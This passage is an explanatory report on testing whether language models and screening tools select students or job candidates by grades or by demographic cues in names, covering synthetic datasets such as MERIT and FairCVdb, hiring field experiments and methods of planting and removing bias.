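# Testing whether language models select people by grades or by names, using synthetic school records

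## What the test asks and where it comes from

A bias test with synthetic school records checks whether a language model picks students from a list by their grades or by what their names suggest about gender and origin. Synthetic records are artificial transcripts, CVs or applications in which the tester has set every field, from the mathematics mark to the surname. The tester asks the model for the best candidates and compares its choices with the grades and names.

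A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, and that its developer has then trained further to follow instructions. Given fifty transcripts and a request for the best five, it will return five names, and the list alone doesn't show what produced it. Software of various kinds already does this sort of sifting for employers. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software most large US companies use, must face claims that it discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers, as Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) note in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*

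The test comes in two forms. In a paired test, the model chooses between two candidates with equal records and different names. In a pool test, it picks from many records. The designer draws each group's grades from a separate distribution, often with a built-in difference between the groups' mean grades, called a grade gap. Researchers have run the paired test, or close variants of it, many times. De Rodrigo, Sanchez-Cuadrado and colleagues (2024) proposed the pool test with a grade gap clearly in *The MERIT Dataset*, but did not run it on a language model. The evidence on this test comes mostly from related experiments.

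### Why a name might sway a model

In this report, a demographic cue is anything in a record that suggests gender or origin. Most cues are names, though some records carry an explicit label. Names could affect a model's choices because of how models learn. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) explain that language models represent a word's meaning through the words that appear around it, so a group and an attribute become linked if they appear together often enough in the training text.

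Older programs made these links easy to inspect. They turned each word into a vector, a long list of numbers, and researchers could measure how closely two vectors pointed in the same direction. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan did this with names in 2017. According to *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019), they found that names typical of white Americans leaned more towards pleasant words, as opposed to unpleasant ones, than names typical of Black Americans did. In the same way, women's names leaned more towards words about family, as opposed to careers, than men's names did. In their very pessimistic commentary *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) complain that developers had this warning years before they released language models to the public.

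Developers train their models against open prejudice, and the training works on direct questions. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 a standard set of ambiguous questions that invite a stereotyped guess, and 98% of the time it correctly answered that it lacked the information. They also gave the model a shuffled list of words and two names, such as Julia and Ben, and asked it to write one of the names after each word. On this less direct test, GPT-4 and seven other models tended to sort the words along stereotyped lines for 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested.

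Those models date from 2023 and 2024. Apsel and Jones ran the same task on newer models, using fifteen of the stereotypes. They scored each answer by adding the share of career words given to the male name to the share of family words given to the female name, and subtracting one. A perfectly stereotyped answer scores 1 and an even split scores 0. The average across models was 0.49 when they answered at once and 0.30 when they first worked through intermediate steps. Nearly all of that drop came from Claude, which fell from 0.59 to 0.18, and OpenAI's models, which fell from 0.41 to 0.13. Gemini and Llama barely changed.

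Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, used an even simpler test, with no records. They showed small, freely downloadable models a sentence with a blank and asked which of two first names fitted best. On the whole, the models leaned towards names that were female, older, more popular and more typical of white Americans. But the strongest influence was an order effect, a change in the choice caused only by the order of the options. The odds of picking the first name listed were between about 2.5 and 22 times the odds of picking the second, depending on the model. A study that always listed the male candidate first would therefore have appeared to show a very strong preference for men.

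These results give a reason to run the test but little basis for predicting shortlists. In a word-sorting task, the model has only the association to go on, whereas a transcript contains many numbers that bear directly on the request.

### Why real files cannot settle it

Grades, gender, origin and schooling vary together in real student files. If a test used these files instead of synthetic ones, a difference in selection rates between groups could have several causes. A group's selection rate is the share of its candidates that the model selects.

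Suppose two groups have grades that follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions, both with a standard deviation of 10 points, but one group's mean is 70 and the other's is 65. A selector that uses only grades and takes everyone at 80 or above would select about 16% of the first group and 7% of the second. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) uses the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment law that treats a group's selection rate as suspect if it is below 80% of the most-selected group's rate. Here the second group's rate is about 42% of the first's, even though the selector doesn't use names.

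Equal selection rates can also make a selector look fair when it uses group membership. Suppose a second selector adds five points to every record from the lower-scoring group before applying the same cutoff. Both groups now have a selection rate of 16%, but a candidate with 76 from the lower-scoring group gets in while a candidate with 79 from the other group does not. Some people would defend that policy, but it still uses group membership.

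Statistical adjustment is only a partial solution. Economists who study discrimination by human employers have long faced a version of this problem. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) point out in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* that employers see far more about applicants than researchers do, so any gap left after adjustment might come from something only the employer saw. The problem is milder with a language model, since the researcher has the complete text the model received, but real files also contain school names, essays and activities, which are correlated with origin too. Gao and colleagues make this objection to an earlier study that used résumés collected from the web. The candidates differed in education, experience and skills, which made it hard to isolate the effect of the name.

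Synthetic records let the designer set grades and names independently. The designer can give the same marks to a girl with a Spanish name and a boy with an English name, or raise one group's average by exactly five points and leave everything else unchanged.

The test defines merit by the grade in the record, so the better candidate is the one with the higher grade. This definition is narrow, and for real students it can be wrong, because a real grade is somebody's judgement and can be biased. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, investigates whether a student's writing style is enough to skew the marks that a model awards. Synthetic grades avoid this problem within the test because no student earned them and no teacher awarded them. But a model that followed real grades perfectly would still pass on any unfairness in the grading.

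### The field experiments on hiring

Keeping the record the same and changing the name is a method older than language models. Economists and sociologists use it in correspondence experiments, in which they send employers fictitious applications and see which ones get replies.

In the best-known example, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago between July 2001 and May 2002. The jobs were in sales, clerical work, administration and customer service. For most advertisements they sent four résumés, two of higher quality and two of lower quality. At each quality level, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively African American name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh.

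The four résumés that each employer received differed, partly to avoid arousing suspicion, so the common description of them as identical twins isn't quite right. Randomly assigning the names made the comparison fair. Over thousands of applications, the same résumé sometimes carried one kind of name and sometimes the other, so the two sets of résumés were equally good on average.

Résumés with white names drew a callback 9.65% of the time and those with African American names 6.45%, a ratio of about one and a half. Bertrand and Mullainathan also compared this gap with the effect of experience. An extra year of experience raised the chance of a callback by about 0.4 percentage points, so the 3.2-point advantage of a white name equaled the effect of roughly eight more years. A test with school records can likewise report a name effect in grade points, as the number of points that would change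 a candidate's chances as much as changing the name does.

Two further details of the experiment also apply to models. The first is the argument that the gap must reflect the names, because an employer who ranked all applicants by quality and called everyone above some threshold, without regard to race, would have treated the two sets of résumés alike, whoever else had applied. This imaginary employer is an earlier version of the grade-only selector. The second is that better résumés helped white-named applicants more. Their callback rate was 10.8% with better résumés and 8.5% with weaker ones, while the rates for African American names were 6.7% and 6.2%, a difference that chance could easily explain. If a model behaved like this, good grades would help some students less than others, and a test in which every candidate had the same grades could not detect it.

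Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. They sent more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies, aiming for 125 jobs per company, each in a different county. They planned to send four pairs of applications to each job, with one distinctively Black and one distinctively white name in each pair. Employers contacted about 25% of the white-named applicants within thirty days and about 23% of the Black-named ones. After adjustment for other characteristics, the gap was 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the Black contact rate, which is proportionally much smaller than the 2004 gap. Kline and colleagues suggest that very large employers may discriminate less. The applications in their study also had a far higher overall response rate than those in the 2004 study.

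Companies varied widely around the average. The fifth of companies with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gender gap was close to zero, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Models seem to vary in a similar way. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* cites comparisons of student selection in which the size and even the direction of the bias changed between versions of a model. An average across language models could therefore be zero even if most of them had a preference.

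*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of more than 140 correspondence experiments in 30 countries, which found that racial and ethnic discrimination by human employers was widespread and had changed little over time. The paper describes the literature on language models as divided, with some studies reporting an advantage for white or male names and others the reverse.

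### Paired tests and pool tests

The experiment is much cheaper to run on models than on employers, and it allows a true name swap, in which the tester presents the same record twice with only the name changed. A human recruiter would notice the same résumé arriving under two names, but a model that handles each request separately has no memory of the first. Gao and colleagues made this swap for 24,024 pairs of profiles on each of fourteen models.

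The paired test shows the model both candidates at once. Bai and colleagues draw on psychology to argue for this design, since comparing two people reveals hidden biases better than rating each alone. When the records are equal, grades give the model no reason to prefer either candidate. If the tester also shows every combination of name, record and position equally often, which is called counterbalancing, a model that ignores names should pick each group half the time. A reliable departure from half is evidence that the names, or something associated with them, affected the choice. The tester also needs to know how much the answers vary on their own, because a model can respond differently to the same request sent twice, as Keita and colleagues point out.

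The paired test can't measure how much a name counts relative to grades. With the selector that adds points to one group's grades, the favoured candidate wins every paired test with equal grades, whether the bonus is a tenth of a point or five points. But in a pool like the one above, with a mean of 70 and a cutoff of 80, the smaller bonus raises the favoured group's selection rate by only about a quarter of a percentage point, while the larger one roughly doubles it. Real models are less mechanical than this, but a strong preference between candidates with equal grades may still only break ties, and exact ties are uncommon when each student has a dozen marks.

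A pool test can measure the size of the effect because the candidates' grades differ. Some candidates with the less favoured kind of name will have better records, and the tester can see whether they still get in and how far ahead they need to be. The test is also closer to what an admissions office would ask a model to do. Because one group has lower grades on average, the tester can also check whether a model that has just read a hundred transcripts starts marking down that group's strong students too, which is impossible with a single pair of equal candidates. That would be statistical discrimination, which means judging an individual partly by the believed average of their group.

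A grade gap in the pool makes the raw result hard to interpret, because selection rates will differ between the groups even if the model chooses only by grades, as they did for the grade-only selector. The tester has to work out whom that selector would have chosen from the same pool and compare the model's choices with those. Any differences may still have nothing to do with names. A model that averages a dozen marks badly, or gives too little weight to the end of a long list, will make odd choices that affect both groups.

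This difficulty may be part of why so few people have tried the pool test. De Rodrigo and colleagues describe it in a few sentences as a possible use of their generated transcripts. Their own experiments train document-reading models to label the text on a page, and they leave the study of bias to future work. Yashwant and colleagues do something similar to the pool test, ranking synthetic candidates against job descriptions and checking who makes the shortlist. But they kept qualifications and demographic cues from varying together, which suits an audit but rules out a built-in grade gap.

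## Generating school records with a chosen grade gap

The software behind the MERIT Dataset produces school transcripts in bulk and lets the user set the average grade for each group of students in advance. De Rodrigo and colleagues at Comillas Pontifical University in Madrid released the program with 33,000 finished pages. They mainly wanted to train models that read documents, so they put a lot of work into reproducing stamps, shadows and creased paper. For a bias test, the important settings are the ones that tie grades to names.

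### From settings to transcripts

The user starts with a requirements file, which lists the schools, the number of students at each one and the number of subjects per page. It also sets the probability that a student is male or female, the probability of each name origin, and any differences in grades between these groups. The program uses this file to build a table called the blueprint, which has an entry for each page it will generate. Each entry records the student's gender, name origin and grade parameters, so a tester can later look up which group a candidate belongs to.

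Next, the program creates a principal and a secretary for each school. The same two names appear on all of that school's transcripts, so they can't give one of its students an advantage over another. For each student, the program draws a gender and an origin with the chosen probabilities, then picks a name at random from the matching list. The lists cover 17 languages or regions, but the released dataset uses only a few of them.

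The school's template sets the number of subjects on a transcript. For each subject, the program draws one of 26 themes, such as mathematics, and then picks one of several names for that theme, so one student might take algebra and another trigonometry. This variety is useful for training a document reader, but it complicates a selection test because a model could reasonably prefer a candidate with 80 in algebra to one with 80 in an easier subject. Assigning subjects at random keeps this from favouring any group on average, but the differences still add noise, so a tester would do better to give every candidate the same subjects.

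The grades come from normal distributions, and the user sets their means and standard deviations by gender and by name origin. The user can therefore choose the size of the grade gap between groups, or remove the gap by giving the groups equal means.

Finally, the program writes everything into a Word template, converts the result to a PDF and then to an image, and adds a stamp and a signature in slightly varying positions. It also saves a file that records each word's position on the page and a label for what the word stands for. The 417 possible labels include one for the subject and one for the grade in each of the 208 combinations of theme, educational level and language (26 × 4 × 2), plus one for all other text. A second stage uses the 3D graphics program Blender to make each clean page look like a photograph or scan, with folds, shadows and sometimes objects on the desk. On one desktop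 computer, a clean page took about two seconds and the photographic version another 34. A tester who only cares about selection could skip the images and give the model plain text, which rules out reading errors.

The dataset covers 14 schools, seven with transcripts in English and seven in Spanish. Each school has 1,000 students, with transcripts of one, two or three pages. In total there are 16,000 English pages and 17,000 Spanish pages. The numbers of male and female students are almost equal. In the US schools, about 70% of students have English names, and about 10% each have Spanish, Chinese and Indian names. In the Spanish schools, about 69% have Spanish names, 21% have Arabic names and 10% have sub-Saharan African names.

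A pool drawn at random from these students would have groups of very different sizes. Out of 100 students from the Spanish schools, about 35 would be girls with Spanish names and only about five would be girls with sub-Saharan names. Comparisons between groups should therefore use equal numbers from each.

The download on Hugging Face, a public site for datasets and models, is also less convenient for this purpose than the generator. De Rodrigo and colleagues list about 28,000 pages there in each visual style. Each page has two fields, the image and a text string with the page's correct contents, so gender and origin have no separate fields. A tester could guess them from the names, but generating new records and keeping the blueprint would be safer.

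### The grades in the released dataset

De Rodrigo and colleagues derived their mean grades from PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. The table gives the PISA score and the resulting mean for each name origin, on a scale of 0 to 100 for the US schools and 0 to 10 for the Spanish ones. The gender means are 66 for girls and 65 for boys in the US schools, and 6.60 and 6.50 in the Spanish schools. Every distribution has a standard deviation of 20 points on the US scale and 2 points on the Spanish one. The figures in the last column are calculated under an assumption about how the program combines origin and gender.

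| Schools | Name origin | Country used | PISA score | Origin mean | Students (girls / boys) | Group mean if averaged (girls / boys) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | English | United States | 490 | 68 | 2,476 / 2,436 | 67.0 / 66.5 |
| US | Spanish | El Salvador | 360 | 46 | 345 / 384 | 56.0 / 55.5 |
| US | Chinese | China | 528 | 76 | 356 / 329 | 71.0 / 70.5 |
| US | Indian | India | 336 | 44 | 354 / 320 | 55.0 / 54.5 |
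| Spanish | Spanish | Spain | 477 | 6.54 | 2,423 / 2,426 | 6.57 / 6.52 |
| Spanish | Arabic | Morocco | 356 | 4.56 | 719 / 716 | 5.58 / 5.53 |
| Spanish | Sub-Saharan | Senegal | 306 | 4.06 | 365 / 351 | 5.33 / 5.28 |

Each grade depends on two random draws, one from the distribution for the student's name origin and one from the distribution for the student's gender. De Rodrigo and colleagues say only that the program combines the draws. It probably averages them, since adding them would usually give a grade above 10, but anyone who uses the generator should check this assumption in the code.

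The grade is G = (O + S)/2, where O is the origin draw and S is the gender draw. For a girl with a Spanish name in a Spanish school, the mean of G is (6.54 + 6.60)/2 = 6.57. For a girl with an Arabic name, it is (4.56 + 6.60)/2 = 5.58. If the two draws are independent, the variance of G is (2² + 2²)/4 = 2, so the standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41, in every group.

The gap between girls with Spanish names and girls with Arabic names is therefore 0.99 points, or 0.7 standard deviations. The pass mark in Spain is 5, so about 13% of grades would be fails for girls with Spanish names, compared with about 34% for girls with Arabic names.

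Averaging halves the gap in the settings, which a designer could easily overlook. The origin means for Spanish and Arabic names are 1.98 points apart, but the groups end up only 0.99 points apart. Getting a gap of five points out of 100 requires entering means that are ten points apart. Averaging also makes the gender gap the same for every origin, so changing these means alone could not produce a pool in which girls do worse than boys among students with Arabic names but better among everyone else.

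If the program picked one of the two draws at random for each grade instead of averaging them, the group means would be the same, but the standard deviation for girls with Arabic names would be about 2.2 rather than 1.4.

De Rodrigo and colleagues also don't specify whether the program makes its draws once per student or again for every subject, and this choice matters even more. With one pair of draws per student and nothing added, all the grades on a twelve-grade transcript would be the same, and students' averages would have a standard deviation of 1.41. With new draws for every subject, high and low grades largely cancel out, and the standard deviation of the averages falls to 1.41/√12, or about 0.41. The gap is 0.99 points in both cases, but with new draws for every subject it amounts to 2.4 standard deviations of the students' averages.

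In a random pair of girls, one with a Spanish name and one with an Arabic name, the girl with the Arabic name has the higher average 31% of the time if the program draws once per student, but only 4% of the time if it draws separately for every subject. The pool test relies on strong candidates from the lower-scoring group, and separate draws would produce hardly any.

Real students are somewhere in between, since someone who is good at mathematics tends to be good at physics too. A designer can imitate this by drawing a general level for each student and then adding a smaller random amount for each subject. If the general level has standard deviation a and the subject amounts have standard deviation b, a student's average over n subjects has standard deviation √(a² + b²/n). With a = 1.2, b = 0.75 and twelve subjects, the standard deviation would still be about 1.41 for single grades and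 about 1.22 for students' averages.

Two smaller problems come from the grading scales. Normal distributions have no upper limit, so without a cap about 2% of the grades of girls with Chinese names would be above 100. Cutting these grades off at 100 would lower the group's mean slightly. Some of the US schools print letters from F to A instead of numbers. If every grade from 80 to 89 becomes a B, many candidates will look equal even though the program gave them different grades, so numeric grades are better for a selection test.

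Even with the right settings, a small pool won't have exactly the chosen gap. With 20 girls with Spanish names and 20 with Arabic names, whose averages have a standard deviation of 1.41, the actual gap would be between 0.1 and 1.9 points in 95% of pools. This isn't a problem as long as the tester uses the grades on the transcripts rather than the means in the settings.

### A large gap by origin and almost none by gender

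Under the averaging assumption, girls outscore boys by 0.05 points out of 10 in the Spanish schools and by 0.5 points out of 100 in the US schools. Both gaps are less than a twentieth of a standard deviation. The largest origin gap, between Chinese and Indian names in the US schools, is 16 points out of 100, which is 32 times the gender gap in those schools.

The released transcripts could therefore show how a model treats name origin when one group has lower average grades. For gender, they could only show how it treats two groups with similar average grades. A tester would have to generate new records to find out whether a model starts penalizing boys after reading a pool in which boys do worse.

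The gender gap is so small partly because de Rodrigo and colleagues averaged the PISA results for mathematics, reading and science. Girls usually do much better than boys in reading, while boys are often slightly ahead in mathematics, so much of the difference disappears in the average. De Rodrigo and colleagues suggest that a future version should group subjects into blocks to reproduce these differences. That would make a harder test, because a model asked to pick students for an engineering course could favour boys because of their mathematics grades or because they are boys. The tester would have to compare the choices with the grades in the relevant subjects to tell which.

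### Can PISA results stand in for grades?

De Rodrigo and colleagues used PISA data instead of releasing a dataset with an invented bias. They considered PISA the most objective data available because it tests the same fields at a consistent level of difficulty in many countries.

PISA scores are not school grades, though, so they estimated a conversion from PISA's own explanation of what its scores mean. All their published pairs of numbers fit a simple rule in which 400 PISA points correspond to a grade of 5 out of 10, every 100 points above that add two grade points, and every 100 points below it subtract one. The rule compresses the bottom of the scale. Spain's 171-point lead over Senegal becomes 2.48 grade points, but it would be 3.42 if the upper rate applied to the whole scale. The size of the gap in the dataset therefore depends quite a lot on how they chose to convert one scale into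 the other.

Some of the national scores are also less reliable. The figure for China covers only Hong Kong and Macao. The figure for India is the average of two regions that took part in an extension of the 2009 test, and India has not participated since. The figure for Senegal comes from the 2017 PISA for Development programme, while most of the others come from PISA 2022.

The more serious objection is that the dataset applies these averages from schools in El Salvador, India and Morocco to students in the United States and Spain. Families who emigrate differ from those who stay, their children go to different schools, and many students with Indian or Arabic names have always lived in the country where they go to school. Indian immigrants in the United States are unusually well educated, yet students with Indian names have the lowest mean in the US schools because of a test that pupils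 in two parts of India took in 2010. El Salvador is also a strange choice for Spanish names, because far more Hispanic Americans have roots in Mexico.

The Spanish names show how arbitrary the result can be. Their origin mean is 46 out of 100 in the US schools, because El Salvador represents them there, and 6.54 out of 10 in the Spanish schools, because Spain does. The mean of 68 for English names has a different flaw, which is that it comes from the average for all students in the United States, including those with Spanish, Chinese and Indian names.

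For the selection test, the tester needs to know the grade gap, but the gap doesn't need to be realistic. The tester gives the model the transcripts and can compare its choices with the grades on them, wherever those grades came from.

The objection does matter if people read the dataset as a description of real students, and de Rodrigo and colleagues encourage this reading a little by saying they tried to replicate a representative demographic context for each country. It could also matter for training, because a model trained on thousands of pages that pair Arabic and African names with low grades might learn the association that a bias test looks for.

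The gap also runs in the same direction as some common stereotypes, with Chinese names at the top and Arabic and African names near the bottom, so a model that selected by stereotype would often choose the same students as one that selected by grades. This is easy to fix by generating a second set of records with the mean grades reversed, so that students with Arabic names have the higher grades. Comparing the two sets then shows whether the model's choices change as much as the grades do.

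### What de Rodrigo and colleagues tested

In their experiments on MERIT, de Rodrigo and colleagues trained three models from the LayoutLM family, which use the words on a page together with their positions and the page's appearance. The models had to label each word, for example by identifying a number in a certain column as the mathematics grade for a certain year. They could only label words, so they could not have picked the best five students.

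For each language, de Rodrigo and colleagues trained models on transcripts from five schools and tested them on transcripts from the other two. They supplied the exact words and positions, so the models didn't have to read the print. They reported F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the correct labels it finds. A perfect score is 1. On clean pages, LayoutLMv2 scored 0.55 and LayoutLMv3 0.35 in English, and LayoutXLM scored 0.60 in Spanish. The same models score between 0.76 and 0.90 on older collections of forms with only four kinds of label.

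Models trained on clean pages did worse on the photographic ones, with scores between 0.27 and 0.38. Training on photographic pages raised the scores to between 0.45 and 0.64. The transcripts are hard for models of this kind to read. But de Rodrigo and colleagues did not break the scores down by the gender or origin of the name on the page, so the results don't show whether the models read transcripts from some of these groups less accurately than others.

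De Rodrigo and colleagues left for later a study of whether the suspicion of bias is justified and what drives it. Their published work since then is still about reading. The dataset paper appeared in *Pattern Recognition* in April 2026, and in the abstract they again present MERIT as a tool for measuring bias but report only the labelling benchmark. A few months earlier, they had deposited the original English and Spanish samples in the research archive Zenodo, which at least makes it easier for someone else to run the bias test.

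In *VERSE*, a follow-up from January 2026, De Rodrigo, Lopez-Lopez and Boal studied models closer to the kind that an admissions office might use. They used the Spanish part of MERIT to train models that take both images and text, then tested them on 152 images of real, anonymised transcripts from ten schools. They looked for groups of pages on which a model made many mistakes, worked out what those pages had in common, and added synthetic pages with the same features to the training data. After this, Donut and Idefics2, which can run on an institution's own computers, matched or beat GPT-4 and Pixtral, which the researchers accessed as online services. GPT-4's task was to extract the information from each page, though it could also have been asked to rank the students.

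The selection test still appears to be unpublished. The project's developers say they are "actively working" on bias detection, according to Ecosyste.ms' *MERIT-Dataset*, a directory entry for the code. Ecosyste.ms also lists MERIT-Students, a related project by the lead author that merges the MERIT data with pictures from FairFace, a collection of face photographs labelled by race, gender and age. Records with photographs would give a model a demographic cue besides the name, and a tester could vary the two separately to see which has more influence.

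## Injecting bias into past decisions instead of grades

MERIT's generator puts the difference between groups into the grades. A designer can instead leave the grades alone and put the difference into a later step, such as a recruiter's score for each candidate or an admissions committee's decision. Suppose a boy and a girl both average 80, but an invented committee gives the boy a score of 80 and the girl 75. The bias is then entirely in the committee's scores.

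The invented scores can only affect a model trained on them, so the designer trains a model to predict the committee's scores from the records, then checks whether its predictions for new candidates repeat the five-point penalty. A selection test measures a preference that a finished model already has, so the two tests can give different results. A model that had no preference before this training may learn the penalty almost perfectly, and one that had a strong preference may lose it if the training scores are fair. Any employer or university that trains a screening tool on its own past decisions risks teaching it the biases in them.

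*ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet et al., 2025) uses the term "label bias" for bias in the decisions, because the decision is the label that a model learns to predict. In its example, a lender turns down 10% of the people from a poor neighbourhood who could have repaid a loan. The paper distinguishes this from measurement bias, in which the record itself misrepresents the person. For example, if a lender measures job stability by days worked in the past three years, women who took maternity leave look less stable than they are. In real school records, a single grade can involve both kinds of bias, because a teacher's biased mark is a decision that then becomes a qualification on the transcript.

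### FairCVdb

*Bias in Multimodal AI* (Peña, Serna and colleagues, 2020) introduced FairCVdb, a set of 24,000 synthetic CVs for studying how models learn from biased scores. The version in *Human-Centric Multimodal Machine Learning* (2023) gives each candidate a gender, one of three ethnic groups, a photograph of a real face and a short biography from the web. Each candidate also has seven competencies: education, availability, experience, the presence of a recommendation letter, and proficiency in three languages. The candidates come from four professional sectors, and each sector has a suitability value for the job on offer.

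A weighted sum produces the score:

T = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + α₇x₇ + αₛS + β

Here the x values are the competencies, S is the suitability value, and the α values are weights that the designers set by hand after consulting a recruitment expert. β is a small random amount, so two identical candidates can get slightly different scores. Gender and ethnicity don't appear in the formula, which makes T a blind score. To make the gender-biased scores, the designers penalize women. For the ethnicity-biased scores, they penalize one group and give another a matching bonus. An interactive version, *FairCVtest Demo* (2020), lets the user choose the amount of bias and see how a candidate's score changes.

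In the 2020 experiments, Peña and colleagues trained a small neural network on these scores. They compared its predictions for men and women using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. When the network was trained on the biased scores with the gender field included, the divergence was 0.45. Without the gender field, it was close to zero even though the training scores were just as biased, because the network couldn't identify the women and so couldn't learn to penalize them.

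The divergence rose again, to 0.17, when the network also received a numerical summary of each photograph from a face-recognition program. Nobody had trained that program to recognize gender, but its output contained enough information about gender for the network to learn part of the penalty.

### Language models trained on the biased scores

In *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with the biographies. They used BERT and RoBERTa, two early language models that turn text into numbers but cannot answer requests as a chatbot does. They kept both models fixed and trained only a small scoring network, which received the seven competencies and the numbers for each biography, but no gender field. After training it on 19,200 profiles, they used it to rank the remaining 4,800 and shortlisted the top 500.

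Half of the best 500 candidates by blind score were women. The table gives the results with BERT, including those for two countermeasures. The last three columns show how many of the best candidates by blind score made the shortlist.

| Training of the scoring network | Women on the shortlist | Best men found | Best women found | Best candidates found overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind scores | 51.4% | 76.8% | 79.6% | 78.2% |
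| Biased scores | 30.6% | 87.6% | 54.8% | 71.2% |
| Biased scores, revealing words removed | 49.2% | 74.4% | 76.4% | 75.4% |
| Biased scores, gender suppressed in training | 45.8% | 86.4% | 79.6% | 83.0% |

With the biased scores, the shortlist had 347 men and 153 women. It left out 113 of the 250 women who belonged on it and included 128 men who didn't. RoBERTa gave a similar result, with 33% women. An employer using either tool would have discriminated against women and hired from a weaker shortlist.

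The first countermeasure is to find and mask words that strongly affect the predicted score. Some were obvious, such as "husband". Others reflected what men and women in the biographies tended to do. In the education sector, "psychology" and "health" were among the influential words for women, and "engineering" and "economics" were among those for men. After Peña and colleagues masked these words and the names and retrained the network on the same biased scores, the shortlist was almost evenly split.

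The second countermeasure adds a classifier that predicts gender from the scoring network's internal numbers. Training rewards the network for predicting the scores well and for making the classifier less accurate. This left a somewhat larger gender gap but found the most good candidates, even more than training on the blind scores did. Peña and colleagues suggest that hiding gender made the network rely more on the other features. That doesn't explain why the network beat one whose training scores contained no gender penalty. They give only one figure for each set-up, so some of the difference may be chance.

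The experiment shows little about the prejudices of BERT or RoBERTa, although the paper's title mentions large language models. The scoring network learned the penalty from the designers' scores, and could do so because the language models supplied information about gender. Training on the blind scores doesn't reveal a language model's own preference either, because that training would tend to remove it.

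The newer *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, 2026) compares more models. It uses FairCVdb with nine ways of turning text into numbers, including two from OpenAI. With the original biographies, a classifier guessed gender correctly for 97% to 99.5% of candidates. After names, pronouns and titles were removed, it was still right for 75% to 80%, and it was most accurate with OpenAI's larger model.

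Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys also trained scoring networks on the biased scores and checked how many of the 100 best candidates made the networks' top 100. With the original biographies, the share was 49 to 63 percentage points higher for men than for women. Suppressing gender in training reduced the gap to between 19 and 49 points, and removing the explicit cues from the text reduced it to between 9 and 21. Doing both didn't consistently reduce it further. As they acknowledge, real CVs are messier and probably reveal gender in more ways.

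### Students with a fair result and a biased one

A fixed penalty is easy to check, but people don't discriminate by a fixed amount. Lenders (2024), in *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Antwerp, objects that researchers often add bias to data by changing decisions for one group at random, whatever the individuals are like. Developers may also build the same assumptions into both the data and their remedy, which makes the remedy look better than it is.

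Lenders and Calders avoided this in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML* (2022) by getting the bias from people. They started with real records of 428 girls and 428 boys in secondary school and treated each student's actual exam result as the fair label, since every student had a chance to sit the exam. 84% of the girls and 81% of the boys passed. Participants then saw eight profiles at a time, with details such as study time and alcohol consumption, and ranked the students and predicted their grades. Some participants first saw material suggesting that boys do worse at school, meant to trigger that stereotype.

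In one version of the biased label, the bottom two students in each ranking become fails, the top two become passes, and the other four keep their real results. Among students who really passed, 30% of boys and 15% of girls become fails. With the predicted grades instead, the figures are 23% and 12%. Either way, boys who passed are about twice as likely as girls to get an undeserved fail.

Part of this came from judgements about habits. Among students who drank very heavily, the rate of undeserved fails was slightly higher for girls (37%) than for boys (34%), but far more boys were in that group. Sex also affected predictions directly. In a preliminary experiment, Lenders changed only the sex on student profiles, and some profiles got lower predicted grades as boys.

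A researcher who has both labels can detect a remedy that only looks fair. Lenders trained models on the biased label, applied four methods for reducing discrimination, and tested the predictions against the real exam results. One method changes some of the labels before training, and another repeatedly changes how much each error counts. Both made the predicted pass rates of boys and girls more equal, but their predictions of who had really passed were less accurate than with no remedy. Lenders calls this window dressing. A researcher with only the biased label would have judged both methods successful.

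### Can people find a planted gap?

In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used synthetic candidates to test people instead of models. They generated 10,000 job candidates and 34 vacancies, ran a program that suggests vacancies to candidates, and built a dashboard, FairAware, that shows how different groups fare. Then they asked 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers to look for biases.

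They planted the differences in the qualifications, as in MERIT, and not in the decisions. Women have two fewer skills on average and a 15% higher probability of a gap in their CV. Candidates aged 54 and over also have two fewer skills, and those who don't speak Dutch are less likely to have higher levels of education. The program scores each match by the share of the required skills the candidate has. All skills come from a pool of 18, so if they are drawn at random, having two fewer lowers the expected score by 2/18, or about 11 percentage points.

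The score doesn't depend on gender, so the program is much like a selector that uses only grades in a pool with a grade gap. The formula also leaves out education, so how the planted language gap would affect the suggestions is unclear.

Each participant chose an attribute, such as age or gender, and named the group that fared worst. Of the 70 participants, 42 answered correctly. Fourteen gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "women", and 14 were wrong, mostly because their answers were too vague. People who spent longer on the task did better, and the successful participants were younger on average. Participants also took a test of how well they understood the dashboard. Their scores didn't predict success, and the median was only 43% even after they had used the dashboard. The human resources employees did no better than the job seekers.

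The dashboard prominently displays the worst-scoring groups, so this task was fairly easy. Another task asked what else might have influenced the gap, and only ten people used the diagram designed to help with it. The study therefore gives little evidence that participants could distinguish a program that penalizes women from one that counts skills the women in this dataset happen to lack.

### Grades, decisions or group proportions

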